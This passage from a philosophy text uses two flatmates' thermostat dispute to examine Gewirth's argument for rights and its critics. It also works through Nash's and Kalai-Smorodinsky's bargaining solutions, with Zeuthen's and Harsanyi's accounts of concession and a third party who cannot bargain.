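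But this assumes that Caligula has to claim a right, which depends on the fourth step. Gewirth argued that if Ann denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she has to accept that others may take both away. She then accepts that she may go without them, which contradicts her belief that she must have them.

The contradiction is doubtful, because "must" and "may" can express different things. It can be true both that Ann must have her freedom, meaning she can't achieve her purposes without it, and that others may take it, meaning they have no duty not to. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors swim to a plank that will hold only one. Each must have the plank to survive, and each can fight for it while accepting that the other does nothing wrong by fighting too. Hobbes described people without a government in much this way. He said they have a "right" to whatever they need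 to preserve themselves, but he meant a liberty to take it, which places no duty on anyone else.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that an agent can refuse to make rules for other people. She can decline to forbid them to interfere with her without permitting it, and still do what she can to stop them. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that people can claim rights only where a society has established rules of a certain kind. Without such rules, he thought, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque in a society that had no money. Defenders of Gewirth can answer MacIntyre more easily than they can answer Williams, since someone can believe that others ought not to starve her even if her language has no word for a right.

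Deryck Beyleveld answered a long list of objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), arguing that an agent cannot stay neutral about interference. Ann needs her freedom for anything she might ever want, so if she values any purpose, she is committed to opposing the removal of that freedom against her will. When she says that others ought not to interfere, she speaks from her own standpoint and need not show that they have reasons of their own to comply. On this view, Bernard Williams's agent, who makes no rules for others, does not take her own needs seriously enough.

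This makes it more plausible that Ann has to say "others ought not to interfere", but only by weakening what she means. If she means only that she opposes losing what *she* needs, then Ben must also oppose losing what *he* needs. She can accept this and still interfere with him, as each sailor can accept that the other needs the plank. If she means something stronger, which would bind her too if their positions were reversed, then the sixth step follows. But neither Gewirth nor Beyleveld seems to have shown that she has to mean this.

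Beyleveld would reply that Ann bases her claim on being an agent, and since Ben is an agent too, she must from her own standpoint accept the same claim from him. This resembles Korsgaard's step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, and Ann can resist it in the same way, by saying that she opposes the interference because the freedom is hers.

The argument works much better against people who already claim rights. Most people resent being robbed and think the thief has wronged them. A burglar who feels wronged when someone steals his van cannot consistently deny that property owners have claims on him. Beyleveld later developed more modest arguments of this kind, which start from a commitment that a person could in principle give up, such as a belief in human rights.

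Even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would not give Ann and Ben a shared goal. Neither would have the right to settle the dispute by locking the other out or threatening violence, but they could respect each other's rights at either 18 °C or 24 °C. Gewirth ranked goods by how necessary they are for action, so if the cold made Ben seriously ill, his health would come before Ann's comfort. If the cold only annoyed him, they would need some other way to choose a temperature.

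### Striking a bargain

Ann and Ben might choose one by bargaining, which requires neither of them to care about the other or to recognise any rights. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who can both gain from an agreement. Each person's gain is the utility of the agreement minus the utility of having no agreement, and the solution is the agreement that gives the largest product of the two gains.

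Suppose the dial has three settings, and the landlord will shut off the heating if Ann and Ben fail to agree. Both give this outcome a utility of 0, so Ann finds it exactly as bad as 24 °C and Ben finds it exactly as bad as 18 °C. Their gains are then the same as the utilities we found earlier from the gambles they would accept:

| Room temperature | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Product | Product with Ann's scale × 10 |
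|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 °C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 24 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product is largest at 21 °C. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so 21 °C still has the largest product, whereas the same change moved the highest *total* to 18 °C. Adding a constant to her utilities also changes nothing, because it raises her utility from having no agreement by the same amount. They could also toss a coin between 18 °C and 24 °C, but each would then expect a gain of only 0.5, so the product would be 0.25.

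Nash proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions in every bargaining problem of this kind. First, no other possible agreement is better for one person and no worse for the other. Second, if the two people's positions are exactly alike, they gain equally. Third, changing the units or the zero of either person's scale does not change the agreement. Fourth, removing an option they would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

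An older account by the economist Frederik Zeuthen helps explain why self-interested people might end up there. Suppose Ann demands 18 °C and Ben proposes 21 °C. Ann can have 0.6 by giving in or 1 by winning, so she should hold out only if the risk of a breakdown is below 40%. Ben would get 0 at 18 °C, which is no better than a breakdown, so he can hold out at any risk. Ann therefore gives way. If Ben then demands 24 °C, he is the one who should give way. He can have 0.7 by accepting 21 °C, so he should hold out only if the risk is below 30%, while Ann has nothing to lose by refusing. In 1956 John Harsanyi showed that if the person less willing to risk a breakdown always makes the next concession, the bargaining leads to Nash's solution.

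Ann and Ben still want different temperatures. They agree on 21 °C because both prefer it to having no heating. This shared preference is narrower than a shared goal, and it depends on what each could get without a deal.

Suppose Ben buys a heater for the spare room, and sleeping there is worth 0.6 to him. At 21 °C he now gains only 0.1 from an agreement, so the product of their gains falls to 0.06. They can raise it to 0.08, the highest possible, by rolling a die each evening and setting the dial to 24 °C on a five or a six and to 21 °C otherwise. Ann's expected utility is then 0.4 and Ben's is 0.8, so their gains are 0.4 and 0.2. Ben gets a warmer room although neither of their preferences about temperature has changed. If Ann had the heater instead, and sleeping alone in a cool spare room was worth 0.6 to her, Nash's solution would be a coin toss between 18 °C and 21 °C. If each had a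 room worth 0.8 to them, no agreement would benefit both.

People can also gain by being less afraid of conflict. In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used a related method to divide evenings between two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who disturb each other when both play. The trumpeter would rather both played than neither, while the pianist would prefer silence to both playing. Braithwaite's method gave the trumpeter more evenings because he had less to fear from a failure to agree. Rawls objected that a share based on the power to threaten is not a just one. Even if the method correctly predicts what bargainers will do, that does not show the result is fair.

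There is also more than one reasonable way to divide the gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) dropped Nash's condition about lost options. In their solution, each person gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Ann and Ben would set the dial to 21 °C ten nights in eleven, on average, and to 18 °C on the other, so that each expected a gain of about 0.64. If the 24 °C setting broke, the most Ben could gain would fall from 1 to 0.7, and he would have to accept 18 °C two nights in seven. Under Nash's solution, the broken setting would make no difference, because they were not going to use it. Someone who thinks a fair settlement should reflect the loss of a possible gain may prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, but wanting to reach an agreement is not a reason to choose one solution over the other.

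Once they have agreed, each also needs a reason to keep the agreement. Ben may do better by breaking it if he can turn up the dial after Ann falls asleep, just as Rosa and Max would each do better by confessing after promising to stay silent. Putnam warns that when self-interest is people's only motive for following norms, some will take the benefits without doing their share, and others will resort to violence when the norms go against them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others who keep theirs, because such people get offers of cooperation that cheats do not. This gives Ben a good reason to be honest if Ann can tell what he is like, but the reason is weaker if he can cheat without anyone finding out.

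### The person who cannot reach the dial

Suppose Ben's elderly mother also sleeps in the room and wants it at 24 °C. She can't reach the dial, has nothing to offer in exchange, and couldn't make anyone worse off by refusing a deal. On James's principle, her wish counts as much as an equally strong wish of Ann's. Gewirth's principle gives her a right to warmth if the cold endangers her health, even if nobody cares about her. In Nash's solution, she counts only if Ann or Ben cares about her, because the product includes only their utilities.

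James's principle adds impartiality to the wants people start with, and Gewirth's adds a demand for consistency. Both could protect Ben's mother, but Ann can resist each of them. She can reply to James that she isn't trying to be an impartial judge, and to Gewirth that she claims no rights for herself, so she doesn't contradict herself by ignoring the rights of Ben's mother. Bargaining adds only mutual advantage, so Ann needs no new motive to accept a deal at 21 °C, which she already prefers to no heating. She loses that reason if she gets a room of her own that she likes better than any deal. Bargaining also leaves out Ben's mother, who was never a party to it.
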